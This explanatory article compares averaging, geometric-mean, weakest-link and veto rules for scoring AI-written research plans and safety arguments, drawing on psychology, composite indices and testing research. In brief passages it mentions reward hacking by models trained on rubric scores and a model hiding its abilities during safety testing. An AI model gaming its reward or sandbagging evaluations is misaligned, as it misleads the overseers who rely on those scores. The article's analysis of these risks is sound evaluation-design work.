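# Weakest-link and averaged scoring of AI-produced plans and safety arguments

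## What is scored, and the rules for combining marks

A reader deciding whether to fund an AI-produced research plan, or whether to trust an AI-produced argument that a system is safe, usually marks it on several separate criteria, such as soundness of method, cost and clarity. The marks must then be combined into a single number or a yes-or-no decision. An averaging rule lets a high mark on one criterion make up for a low mark on another, while a weakest-link rule sets the overall score equal to the lowest mark. The choice of rule matters most when the work contains a decisive flaw, meaning a defect that makes the plan or conclusion unacceptable however good everything else is. Psychologists have studied such rules since the 1930s, mostly in connection with hiring. AI developers now face the same choice, and they often also use the combined score to train the model that wrote the work.

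### The work, the judge and the use of the score

An AI-written research plan sets out a question, a method for answering it and usually a budget of time, money or computing power. An AI-written safety argument supports a conclusion about risk, for instance that a company can release a model without serious danger. Its most formal version is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A research plan with a mediocre method may still produce something useful, but one faulty step in a safety argument may leave its conclusion with no support, even if the other steps are carefully written.

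The judge who gives the marks may be a person or an AI model, and normally works from a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with weights. In *Autorubric*, which describes a software framework for this kind of marking, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) distinguish holistic rubrics, which produce one overall score, from analytic rubrics, which produce a separate mark for each criterion. They favour analytic marking. Their software gives an AI judge one criterion at a time, because a judge who marks everything together tends to merge separate qualities into one impression. It can also give the same criterion to several judges and combine their verdicts by majority vote, weighted vote, a single favourable vote, or unanimity, which gives every judge a veto. Anyone using several judges must therefore choose a rule for combining marks across judges as well as across criteria.

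People use the score to rank work, to accept or reject it, or to train a model. Ranking only requires the scores to be in the right order, but acceptance also requires the scores themselves to be right, which is harder. Rao and Callison-Burch had two AI judges mark three AI research systems on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research. Experts had written 931 criteria for the questions, weighted from 1 for a welcome extra to 3 for a core finding. Both judges put Gemini DeepResearch first, OpenAI DeepResearch second and Grok3 DeepSearch third, although the gap between the top two was statistically significant for only one judge. The judges agreed much less on the scores themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the three systems 0.69, 0.62 and 0.58, while Gemini 3 Flash gave them 0.81, 0.77 and 0.62. With a pass mark of 0.70, one judge would have failed all three systems and the other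 would have passed two.

### The rules

Suppose that the marks on n criteria are x₁ to xₙ, each between 0 and 1, and that the weights w₁ to wₙ are positive and add up to 1.

The weighted mean, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, is the standard averaging rule. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, describe summing or averaging as the default in training on rubrics. In practice, the rule often includes penalties. Rao and Callison-Burch allow negative weights for specified defects. Their formula adds the weights of the criteria that the work meets, subtracts the weights of the defects that the judge finds, divides by the total positive weight and limits the result to between 0 and 1. With five positive criteria of weight 1, a work that meets them all but has a defect of weight −1 still scores 0.8, while a defect of weight −5 reduces any work's score to 0 and so acts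 as a veto.

An AI judge in *Autorubric* may answer that it cannot assess a criterion. The user decides whether to skip that criterion, count it as zero, give partial credit or treat it as failed. Rao and Callison-Burch skipped such criteria in their own benchmark runs unless they noted otherwise. Skipping removes the criterion from the average, so a plan that doesn't discuss its risks can outscore one that discusses them badly.

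The weighted geometric mean raises each mark to the power of its weight and multiplies the results: x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ. A mark of zero on any criterion makes the whole score zero. Otherwise, a higher mark on one criterion can still make up for a lower mark on another, but in proportion. With equal weights, if one mark is halved, another must double to keep the score the same. The plain product, x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ, ranks works in the same order as the equal-weight geometric mean, but when marks are below 1 it gets smaller as criteria are added. Marks of 0.9 throughout give 0.59 on five criteria and 0.21 on fifteen, so a pass mark that suits a short rubric would be far too severe for a long one.

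The minimum, or weakest-link rule, scores a work by its lowest mark. The result is a number, so it can be used to rank works as well as reject them. A conjunctive rule gives only a pass or a fail, and a work must meet every criterion to pass. *Probabilistic Subset Conjunction* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2005) places this rule in a family where an option is acceptable if it is satisfactory on at least t of m criteria. Setting t equal to m gives the conjunctive rule, and setting t equal to 1 gives the disjunctive rule, under which a single strength is enough. The conjunctive rule has a practical advantage over the minimum because the criteria need not share a scale. The judge needs only a sensible cut-off for each criterion, whereas to take a minimum the judge must believe that 0.4 on cost is as bad as 0.4 on soundness of method.

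A veto, or gate, is a condition that fails the work regardless of its other marks. A mixed rule places vetoes on a few criteria and averages the marks on the rest.

With a single holistic mark, the judge reads the whole work and gives one number. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, describes a version that is common in training, called "implicit aggregation", in which an AI judge receives all the criteria with their weights and returns one overall score. Under "explicit aggregation", the AI judge marks each criterion and a formula adds up the weighted marks. Implicit aggregation spares the designer from tuning numerical weights, a process Wolfe calls fragile, but as with any holistic mark, nobody can tell which rule the judge used to combine the criteria.

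Researchers can sometimes infer the rule a judge uses to combine scores from a large number of judgments. *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists* (Ganzach, 1997) reanalysed the ratings of 29 clinicians who had each judged the likelihood of psychosis from the same 861 personality-test profiles. If two profiles have the same average but different spreads, a judge who averages will rate the patients alike, while one who attends mainly to the most alarming score will rate the patient with the uneven profile as more ill. Spread significantly affected the ratings of 25 of the 29 clinicians, who gave extra weight to the most pathological signs, and the effect was stronger among experts than among trainees. The experts were about as accurate as the trainees, with ratings that correlated with the hospital's diagnosis at 0.285 and 0.281 respectively. Ganzach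 cautions that the test scores predicted the diagnosis only weakly, and that in this situation the choice of strategy can make little difference to accuracy.

### The power mean, and two plans

One formula connects the mean, the geometric mean and the minimum. The power mean is

Mₚ = (w₁x₁ᵖ + w₂x₂ᵖ + … + wₙxₙᵖ)^(1/p)

where p is a number that the designer of the rule chooses. At p = 1 the powers disappear and the weighted mean remains.

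The formula is undefined at p = 0, where it would require dividing by zero, but it has a limit there. For p close to 0, each xᵢᵖ is approximately 1 + p·ln xᵢ. Because the weights add up to 1, the expression in brackets is approximately 1 + p·(w₁ ln x₁ + … + wₙ ln xₙ). Its logarithm divided by p therefore tends to w₁ ln x₁ + … + wₙ ln xₙ, which is the logarithm of the weighted geometric mean.

As p goes to minus infinity, the weighted power mean approaches the smallest mark, m. Factoring m out of the brackets leaves a weighted sum of the ratios xᵢ/m, each raised to the power p. Terms with a ratio above 1 shrink towards 0, terms with a ratio of 1 equal their weights, and the outer power 1/p brings the sum to 1 in the limit. The weights don't affect the result, so a designer who switches to the weakest-link rule can't make one criterion count more than another, except by leaving the less important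 one off the list.

Suppose two research plans are scored on five equally weighted criteria. Plan A scores 0.9 on four criteria and 0.2 on the fifth, while Plan B scores 0.7 on all five.

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (p = 1) | 0.76 | 0.70 | A |
| Geometric mean (p → 0) | 0.67 | 0.70 | B |
| Power mean at p = −1 | 0.53 | 0.70 | B |
| Power mean at p = −10 | 0.23 | 0.70 | B |
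| Minimum (p → −∞) | 0.20 | 0.70 | B |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.17 | B |

The order changes at a p of about 0.3, which is nearer to the geometric mean (p = 0) than to the ordinary mean (p = 1). Under the ordinary mean, plan A would still win with 0.72 even if its fifth mark fell to zero. Giving the fifth criterion more weight can reverse the result while keeping the ordinary mean, but the criterion would need more than two sevenths of the total weight, and it now has one fifth.

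The result of a rule with a cut-off depends on where the cut-off is set. If every criterion must reach 0.5, plan A fails and plan B passes. If every criterion must reach 0.8, both fail. One of Kohli and Jedidi's intermediate rules requires a plan to reach 0.8 on at least four of the five criteria. Under that rule, plan A passes and plan B fails, because none of plan B's scores reaches 0.8.

With equal weights, the mean, geometric mean and minimum in the table don't depend on which criterion received the 0.2, so plan A scores the same whether its method is unsound or its budget is excessive. The result can differ under a mixed rule, such as averaging the marks only if soundness of method scores at least 0.5. Plan A then fails if the 0.2 is for method, but beats plan B on the average if the 0.2 is for cost.

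### Where the terms come from

Kohli and Jedidi credit *Some Neglected Principles in Aptitude-Testing* (Johnson, 1935) with first drawing attention to conjunctive and disjunctive rules. Robyn Dawes wrote about selection by several criteria in 1964, and Hillel Einhorn proposed a mathematical model of the conjunctive strategy in 1970. *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing* (Ogilvie, 1978) explains the reasoning behind that strategy. A weighted sum is "compensatory" because high values on some pieces of information offset low values on others. In some personnel selection, however, no offset is acceptable. High intelligence, for example, cannot make up for poor eyesight in an applicant for pilot training. Employers therefore set a minimum for each critical ability and rejected anyone who fell below any of them, a practice known as multiple cut-offs.

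Einhorn's formula is less strict than this description suggests. It makes the logarithm of the overall judgment a weighted sum of the logarithms of the separate values. The overall judgment is therefore a product of powers, which is the weighted geometric mean when the weights add up to 1. The "conjunctive" model of this literature thus corresponds to p = 0. Low marks lower the overall judgment heavily, but higher marks elsewhere can still compensate for a moderately low one, which a true cut-off would not allow.

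Einhorn had found the conjunctive model more suitable where a false positive, such as hiring someone who then fails, has serious consequences. Ogilvie tested this by asking people to rate 40 job applicants on six pieces of information, with instructions that made a wrong decision sound more or less serious. A weighted sum described the ratings better overall. The conjunctive model did as well as the weighted sum when the stakes were high in the first experiment, but in a low-stakes condition in the second. These results only weakly support the idea that people change their rule as errors become more serious.

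However, a good fit for the weighted sum does not prove that people average. Kohli and Jedidi fitted two models to records of 569 breast tumours. One was a compensatory model, a logistic regression, and the other classed a tumour as malignant if at least two of seven cell features were of the suspicious kind. The two fitted the data almost equally well. But for a tumour with low values on two of the most informative features and high values on all the others, the compensatory model gave a probability of malignancy of 0.0016, while the counting model gave one above a half. The records contained no such tumour, because cancerous cells tend to change in several ways at once. The rules disagree on uneven profiles like plan A's, so when such profiles are rare, past data offer little help in choosing between the rules.

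Military planners were working on the same problem in the 1960s. MacCrimmon's RAND memorandum *Decisionmaking Among Multiple-Attribute Alternatives* (1968) surveyed ten methods for decisions such as choosing a weapon system. One was additive weighting. Another, "maximin", picks the option whose worst attribute is best, and a third, "satisficing", accepts any option that reaches a set minimum on every attribute. MacCrimmon concluded that combining methods may often be more reasonable than using any single one.

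### The score as a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, some procedure gives the output a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. Wolfe describes two established sources of reward for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from a fixed check, such as whether a program passes its tests. A research plan has no such test, so an AI judge marks it against the criteria in a rubric, and a rule combines the marks into the reward. One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group average. If plans A and B were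 the whole group, scoring by the mean would put plan A above the group average, and training would make plans like it more likely. Scoring by the geometric mean or the minimum would push the model towards plan B. The model may also learn reward hacking, which is raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Wolfe notes, for instance, that AI judges tend to favour longer answers.

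The weights in a rubric can also misstate how much each criterion affects the reward. Fan and colleagues define a criterion's "reward gain" as the judge's average score for answers that satisfy it minus the average for answers that do not. Suppose a rubric has three equally weighted criteria, one clear-cut and two vague. The judge gives 0.9 when an answer satisfies the clear-cut criterion and 0.1 when it does not, but only 0.6 or 0.4 on each vague one. An answer that satisfies only the clear-cut criterion then averages 0.57, which is higher than the 0.43 for an answer that satisfies only the two vague ones.

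In one test by Fan and colleagues, with Mistral-7B as judge, raw scores put 99.0% of pairs in the right order when unequal gains happened to favour the better answer, and 86.4% when they worked against it. To correct for this, Fan and colleagues rescaled every criterion to the same gain using the true labels, which a developer would not normally have. The share of groups in entirely correct order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because stretching the scores on a vague criterion also magnifies the judge's errors on it.

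## Deciding which flaws should override the other marks

Under a mixed rule, somebody has to decide which flaws override the other marks. The criterion a flaw falls under is a poor guide, because the same criterion can cover both minor and fatal flaws. Under resources, for example, running 10% over budget is minor, but needing more computing power than the applicant can ever obtain is fatal. For each flaw, a reviewer can ask, in order, whether the conclusion depends on the flawed part, whether another part does the same job, whether the author can repair the flaw before anyone acts, whether anyone could undo the harm, and how likely the flaw is to be real. The early questions usually take the least work to answer, and they often decide the case before the reviewer has to estimate a probability.

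### Dependence and substitution

To test whether a conclusion depends on a flawed part, the reviewer supposes that the part is missing or wrong and checks whether the conclusion still follows. Suppose an AI system proposes a study of whether a new training method makes models lie less often. Researchers will label 5,000 answers as honest or dishonest, use the labels to train a lie detector, and then run the detector on two models, only one of which had the new training. If the labels are wrong, the detector picks out the wrong answers, and the comparison can't show whether the training reduced lying. Engineers say such steps are in series, because the whole works only if every step works. Adding steps in series lowers the probability that all of them hold. But the study would still give its answer if the plan's literature review were poor or missing.

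A plan for a medical trial might need 200 patients and name three hospitals, each of which could supply all 200. The hospitals are in parallel, meaning the trial can go ahead with any one of them. If a reviewer discovers that one hospital has no suitable patients, that is a real flaw, but it should not override the plan's other marks. Most plans have some parts in parallel and others in series, where every part must work. In this plan, recruitment is in series with the random assignment of patients to treatments, so extra hospitals cannot make up for a mistake in the assignment.

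If a working part counts as 1 and a failed part as 0, a series scores the minimum of its parts and a parallel arrangement scores the maximum. An average fits neither, but it suits work in which each part adds value of its own, such as a survey of ten countries, which keeps roughly nine tenths of its value if it loses one country.

Before relying on a substitute, the reviewer should check that it can fully replace the original. If each hospital could supply only 100 patients, the trial would need two of the three, which is an "at least t of m" rule of the kind Kohli and Jedidi described. The substitute must also be unaffected by whatever disabled the original. If all three hospitals are waiting for the same ethics committee, one refusal stops the trial. Safety arguments with several legs can have this weakness. A company might argue that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon because it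 failed a written test and because novices who worked with it made no progress. Both legs fail if the model was hiding its abilities on both occasions.

### Repair and reversibility

Authors can quickly fix some of the decisive flaws in a draft. An experiment with no control group cannot show that the treatment caused anything, but the author can add one to the plan if the researchers have not started. Once the researchers have treated every participant, it is too late. A reviewer who finds this flaw in time should send the plan back instead of rejecting it for good, and should check the new version rather than accept the author's promise to fix the flaw. If the procedure does not allow a second version, as when a funder ranks final applications, the reviewer has to judge the plan as it stands.

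A flaw is less serious if the harm it causes can be reversed, because overlooking it then leads to a smaller loss. A company that runs a faulty model on its own servers can withdraw it, but once the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), other people keep their copies. The same gap in a safety argument is therefore more serious when the weights are published. Withdrawal only helps if somebody notices the harm in time, so a plan that relies on it also needs monitoring.

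### How sure the finding must be

Many findings are doubtful. A reviewer may suspect that a dataset contains false labels without being able to prove it. Let p be the probability that the flaw is real, and count the result of rejecting the work as zero. Accepting the work gains B if the flaw is not real and loses L if it is. The expected result of accepting is

(1 − p)B − pL = B − p(B + L)

Rejection is the better choice when this is negative, which happens when

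p > B/(B + L)

The probability at which a reviewer should reject depends only on the ratio of the possible loss, L, to the possible gain, B. If the two are equal, the reviewer should reject when the flaw is more likely than not. If L is 99 times B, the threshold B/(B + L) is 1/100, so the reviewer should reject when the probability of the flaw is above 1%.

| Loss if the flaw is real | Reject if p exceeds | Expected result of accepting at p = 5% |
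|---|---|---|
| B/4 | 80% | +0.94B |
| B | 50% | +0.90B |
| 9B | 10% | +0.50B |
| 99B | 1% | −4.00B |
| 999B | 0.1% | −49.00B |

The last column shows that a doubtful finding can justify a veto if the possible loss is severe enough. Every row has the same one-in-twenty chance that something is wrong, but this justifies rejection only in the last two. An average of marks doesn't reflect the difference in severity. If a judge expresses the 5% doubt as a mark of 0.95 on one of five equally weighted criteria and gives full marks on the others, the mean is 0.99 whether the possible loss is B or 999B.

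B is the gain compared with what would happen after a rejection, so it is large when rejection means carrying on with something bad. L is the average loss if the flaw is real, including the times when it causes no harm. If a real flaw would cause a loss of 1,000B one time in ten and otherwise leave the gain intact, L is 0.1 × 1,000B − 0.9B, or about 99B.

A 1% threshold could let anyone block a good plan by raising a worry with a 2% chance of being right. This is a reasonable concern, since few people can tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance, and estimates of p contain error just as marks do. But the reviewer usually has options besides accepting or rejecting the plan, such as investigating the flaw. At p = 5% and L = 99B, an investigation that costs k and settles the question is worth 0.95B − k on average, because the plan goes ahead in the 95% of cases where the flaw is not real. Rejecting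 the plan outright is worth nothing, so the reviewer should hold the plan and investigate if k is less than 0.95B.

The same arithmetic applies to repairs. A repair that takes effort worth c and is certain to remove the flaw yields B − c. This is better than rejecting the plan if c is less than B, and better than accepting it unrepaired if c is less than p(B + L). If L = B and there is a 10% chance that the flaw is real, the repair is worth making if c is less than a fifth of B. If L = 99B and the chance is still 10%, p(B + L) is 10B, so the repair is worth making whenever c is less than B.

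### A failed premise: the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, many results in theoretical computer science that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis lost that premise within a few days. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false values for n variables can satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition names three variables or their opposites, and holds if at least one of them is true. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm can do fundamentally better, meaning that for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm needs 2^(cn) steps. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes how OpenAI disproved it with an algorithm whose exponent is proportional to n·log log n/√(log n), which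 falls below cn for every c once n is large enough.

Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard. A typical proof depends on both the hypothesis and a reduction, which is a method for translating 3-SAT into the new problem. If the translation is efficient, a fast algorithm for the new problem would also solve 3-SAT fast, contradicting the hypothesis. The reductions are still correct. Such a proof would still average 0.80 with a zero for the premise and full marks on four other criteria, but it no longer supports its conclusion.

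Fortnow notes that the failure of the hypothesis does not make its implications false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the implications have fared differently. Vertex Cover and Independent Set, two standard problems about networks, translate into 3-SAT with few enough variables that the new algorithm gives faster algorithms for them too, so the old claims of exponential difficulty are false. For several problems whose solution must form a connected piece of the network, a natural translation needs around n log n variables, too many for the new algorithm to keep its advantage. The claims about those problems have lost their support but have not been refuted. Similarly, a failed premise in a safety argument gives a reviewer reason not to rely on the argument, but it does not show that the system is dangerous.

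Another premise could partly replace ETH. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) turned to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. It rules out algorithms for 3-SAT with an exponent such as n^0.99, but permits exponents only slightly smaller than n, including OpenAI's. Brunner and colleagues proved that the existing reductions carry this weaker limit over to other problems. For example, Vertex Cover still has no algorithm with an exponent of n^0.99 if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true. The repair took a few weeks and left a slightly weaker conclusion.

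This repair could not recover some of the more precise results. In one problem, the task is to find a set of mutually linked points, one from each row of a k-by-k grid. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had ruled out every exponent that grows more slowly than k log k, but the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out only exponents such as k^0.99, which leaves room for a substantial improvement. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, proved seven bounds from a different premise, about the difficulty of finding k mutually linked points in a large network. Six match the growth rate in the old exponents, but they rule out only algorithms that meet an extra technical condition.

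These replacements are less trustworthy if they share the weakness of the original. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, Bill Gasarch published notes from two years earlier on why he believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis and two other conjectures about the speed of algorithms. He believed all three for much the same reasons: many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed, and in his opinion none existed. AI systems then overturned all three in about a month. Gasarch suggests weaker conjectures as replacements, and jokes that these may last only until AI finds the next algorithm. If the main evidence for a replacement is also that human researchers have long failed to refute it, adding it as a separate premise gives less protection than it appears to. Proofs that need no hypothesis avoid this problem, but *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat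 in Constant Depth* (2026) explains that current techniques are far from providing them for general models of computation, so researchers study restricted models instead.

The practical harm was small. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that the version of the algorithm with the best theoretical speed stops being an exhaustive search only for inputs with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store. The algorithm therefore didn't affect anyone who relied on 3-SAT being slow in practice, but it left theorems that needed the hypothesis without a proof. How serious a failed premise is depends on what people were using the conclusion for.

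There was also little doubt about the finding. OpenAI released a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Szeider confirmed that the Lean statement expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound. Anthropic published its own refutation, and two researchers had posted simpler proofs by the time Fortnow wrote, two days after the announcement. A month later, Cook (2026) reported another simplification in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Because p is so close to 1, it exceeds B/(B + L) even when L is quite small, so an argument that still relied on the hypothesis should fail whether the stakes are high or modest.

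### Flaws that other strengths can offset

Accepting flawed work often brings a smaller gain rather than the loss that the rule assumes. A research plan that is badly written or costs slightly too much may still be worth funding, even after the reviewer fully accounts for the flaw. L is then negative, so B/(B + L) is greater than 1 and no probability can exceed it. Such flaws should lower the score without deciding the outcome.

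Statisticians who build composite indices, which combine several measures of a country into one number, have argued over compensability, or how far strengths should offset weaknesses. The Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income, switched from the arithmetic to the geometric mean in 2010, as Herrero, Martínez and Villar (2010) had proposed in a research paper for the United Nations Development Programme. According to the UN's *Technical note 1. Calculating the Human Development Index*, the new formula addressed one of the most serious criticisms of the old one, that it allowed perfect substitution between the three measures. *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, from New York University's Development Research Institute, explains that under perfect substitution an improvement in education counts the same however little education a country has, while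 under imperfect substitution it counts for more where there is less.

China's indices for 2010, for example, were 0.847 for life expectancy, 0.589 for education and 0.584 for income. Their geometric mean is 0.663, while the arithmetic mean would have been 0.673. Offsetting a fall of 0.01 in the education index takes a rise of about 0.015 in the life expectancy index under the geometric mean, compared with 0.01 under the arithmetic mean. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* identifies the new mean as the 2010 change that most altered these trade-offs. But the UN found that it had only a moderate effect on countries' ranks, and that values fell most in countries with uneven development.

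The UN also avoided giving any single mark a veto in its Gender Inequality Index. The index was introduced alongside the revised formula and also uses geometric means. Some countries had no women in parliament, and the UN entered their share as 0.1%, partly because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero and partly because women in those countries still had some political influence. This is reasonable for an index of social conditions, since a country with no women in parliament still has schools and hospitals worth measuring. The same adjustment would be a mistake in a safety argument where a zero means that a step the conclusion depends on has failed.

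The designers of an index may want to reward uneven performance. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 2008) says that an extremely good result on a few indicators may be worth more than many average ones, depending on what the designer intends. To limit the influence of extreme values, it suggests leaving out a country's best and worst scores. The same method would protect an ambitious research plan from one bad mark for presentation, but in a safety case it would remove the lowest mark, which a weakest-link rule relies on.

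Vetoes also sacrifice benefits, which is easy to overlook because nobody sees what a rejected plan would have achieved. Suppose a reviewer rejects 100 plans, each with a 2% chance of containing a serious flaw, and each sound plan would have produced a benefit of B. The rejections give up about 98B in gains. If each flawed plan would have caused a loss of 9B, they prevent only 18B in losses, and the reviewer has done far more harm than good. If the loss would have been 99B, they prevent 198B and are justified, although 98 of the 100 plans were probably sound.

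*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates flaws that override the other marks from those that don't, in a training reward for models that answer questions about images. Each question has its own rubric, which labels every criterion as essential or additional. A score below 0.5 on any essential criterion cuts the reward to zero, whatever the other scores. Scores of at least 0.5 but below 1 on two essential criteria also cut it to zero, though one such score alone does not. Otherwise, if the answer breaks no format rules, the reward is the weighted sum of the scores. The complete system got better average results than a simpler reward, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of cutting the reward to zero. AI models write the rubrics, and if they label an essential criterion as additional, failing it no longer cuts the reward to zero.

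## Setting vetoes and pass marks when marks contain error

Because marks contain errors, each added veto makes sound work more likely to fail. Suppose a conjunctive rule has ten criteria, and the judge wrongly fails sound work on each of them 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, a sound plan passes all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 20 criteria and the same error rate, only 36% of sound plans pass. For 95% of sound plans to pass ten criteria, the rate of false failures would have to be about 0.5% on each.

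These figures change if the errors tend to fall on the same plans, perhaps because the judge marks down a certain style of writing. In the extreme case, the judge fails the same 5% of sound plans on every criterion and passes the other 95%.

A weakest-link score has a similar problem. If a plan is equally good on ten criteria and each mark is the true quality plus a normally distributed error, the lowest mark will be on average 1.54 standard deviations below the true quality. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a plan that deserves 0.7 on all ten criteria will score about 0.55. A plan that deserves 0.9 on nine criteria and 0.55 on the tenth will also score about 0.55, so the score doesn't show that only the second plan has a real weak point. Adding 0.15 to every score would correct the first plan's score but overrate the second plan.

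Kroc and Olvera Astivia (2021), in *The Importance of Thinking Multivariately When Setting Subscale Cutoff Scores*, studied psychological tests that have several scales, each with its own cut-off. If the cut-off is one standard deviation below the mean, 84% of people pass a single scale, and about 9% score within 0.2 standard deviations of the cut-off, where a small error could change the result. With two uncorrelated scales, 70% pass both, and about 16% are that close to passing or failing overall. A correlation of 0.85 between the scales reduces the 16% to about 10%. Adding scales also increases the share of passing people who pass narrowly. Under the same assumptions, 6% of those who pass a single scale score within 0.2 standard deviations of the cut-off, but 48% of those who pass ten uncorrelated scales have at least one score that close.

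Kroc and Olvera Astivia advise setting the cut-offs jointly. A designer can first decide what share of sound plans the whole rule may wrongly reject, then calculate the share that each criterion may wrongly fail. If the overall share is 5% and the errors are independent, each veto may wrongly fail 1.7% of sound plans in a rule with three vetoes, or 0.5% in a rule with ten.

### The case for averaging

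Errors partly cancel in an average. If ten marks have independent errors, their mean has about a third of the error of a single mark, so the plan that deserves 0.7 on every mark would score 0.70, give or take 0.03.

Simple averages also have a good record in prediction. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) compared experts' overall judgments with formulas that added up the same information. Some formulas used weights fitted to past cases by regression, while others put the items on a common scale and weighted them equally. The table gives each method's correlation with the actual outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

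| Outcome | Experts or other judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judges at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judges at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of graduate students by faculty | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of an ellipse, set by a formula | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

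The first row comes from the clinicians whose ratings Ganzach later reanalysed. Although they attended to the most alarming signs, only 5 of the 29 clinicians did better than equal weights. The comparison in the fourth row is weaker than it looks because the admissions committee's ratings were usable for only 23 of the 111 students.

Dawes explains these results by saying that experts are good at choosing what to look at and at marking each item, but bad at combining the marks. The exact weights matter little as long as each has the right sign. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. Fitted weights need about 15 to 20 past cases for each item before they beat equal ones. A rubric with ten criteria would therefore need 150 to 200 past plans with known outcomes, which few funders or AI developers have. According to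 Daniel Kahneman's summary of the finding, quoted in *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013), each score must have some validity and the scores must be comparable.

It is less clear that AI judges should mark criteria separately and leave a formula to combine the marks. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of using language models to grade open-ended answers and compared the results with experts' grades. Giving the model a single rubric reduced the average error most, by 9 to 25 percentage points, while splitting the task into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods. This counts against the separate marking that Rao and Callison-Burch favour. But average error is a poor measure of how well a judge catches rare flaws, since a judge can be close to the experts on most answers and still miss the one fatal defect. A designer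 could ask the judge about each veto separately and use a single-rubric mark for everything else.

### Rare flaws and authors who adapt

One failure can outweigh hundreds of successes in safety decisions, unlike in the grades, ratings and diagnoses that made up most of Dawes's outcomes. If a flawed plan loses 999 times as much as a sound one gains, a formula that judges 990 of 1,000 plans correctly but misses the flaw in the other ten does far more harm than good.

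Remus and Jenicke objected in 1978 that correlations ignore the costs of different mistakes. Dawes replied that most social choices are comparative. A university with a fixed number of places, for example, needs a good ranking of applicants, and correlation measures that well. He added that the critics had not named any cost function that would favour the experts. His reply works for a funder choosing among research plans, but not for a company deciding whether one safety argument is good enough. The company has nothing to rank the argument against, and the ratio of possible loss to possible gain supplies the missing cost function.

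Dawes also states that, for a linear formula to work well, a higher mark on each criterion must predict a better outcome whatever the other marks are. A decisive flaw breaks this condition. If a study has no valid way of measuring its result, a clearer write-up or a lower cost does not make the result valid. In the ellipse experiment, the true value was a sum of products, ij + jk + ik, so a zero for any one variable still left the product of the other two. Equal weights reached 0.97 there, but that does not show that they can handle a decisive flaw.

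These studies also applied their formulas to existing records, so nobody had written a personality profile or an application to score well on the formula that Dawes later tried. An AI model that learns from a score can learn to write for that score, and if an average rewards polish as much as soundness, adding polish may be the easier way to raise it.

### What educational testing found

Universities can require students to pass every course (a conjunctive rule) or only to reach a certain average (a compensatory one). Testing specialists have measured how often each rule gives the wrong result.

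Zieky and Perie note in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* that under a conjunctive rule, the least reliable score controls who passes. They generally think it is sensible to let high scores offset low ones in academic subjects, since people are not equally good at everything. They make an exception for English as a second language, because reading English very well should not make up for being unable to speak it.

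Even if students need every skill, a strict cut-off on each test is not the best way to find those who have them all. Frederic Lord proved this for two tests in 1962. Suppose the errors on the two tests are independent, and a student's true ability is equally likely to be above or below the observed score. A student who scores exactly at the cut-off on both tests passes, but has only a one in four chance of truly meeting both standards. A student who scores just below the cut-off on one test and far above it on the other fails, despite having nearly a one in two chance.

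Yocarini (2019), in *Testing in Higher Education*, simulated first-year students using data from psychology courses at Erasmus University Rotterdam. The simulation gave each student a true ability in 8 or 12 courses, added error to produce test grades from 1 to 10, and varied the reliability of the tests, the correlations between them and the number of resits. The table shows the average results for rules that require a mean grade of 6.0, with different minimums for individual courses. The last row is the conjunctive rule, and the row with a minimum of 4 is the university's actual rule.

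| Minimum grade in each course | Qualified students who fail | Unqualified students who pass | All wrong decisions | Share of passing students who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 55% | 14% | 87% |
| 3 | 6% | 48% | 15% | 88% |
| 4 | 12% | 41% | 18% | 89% |
| 5 | 25% | 29% | 25% | 80% |
| 6 | 37% | 14% | 17% | 55% |

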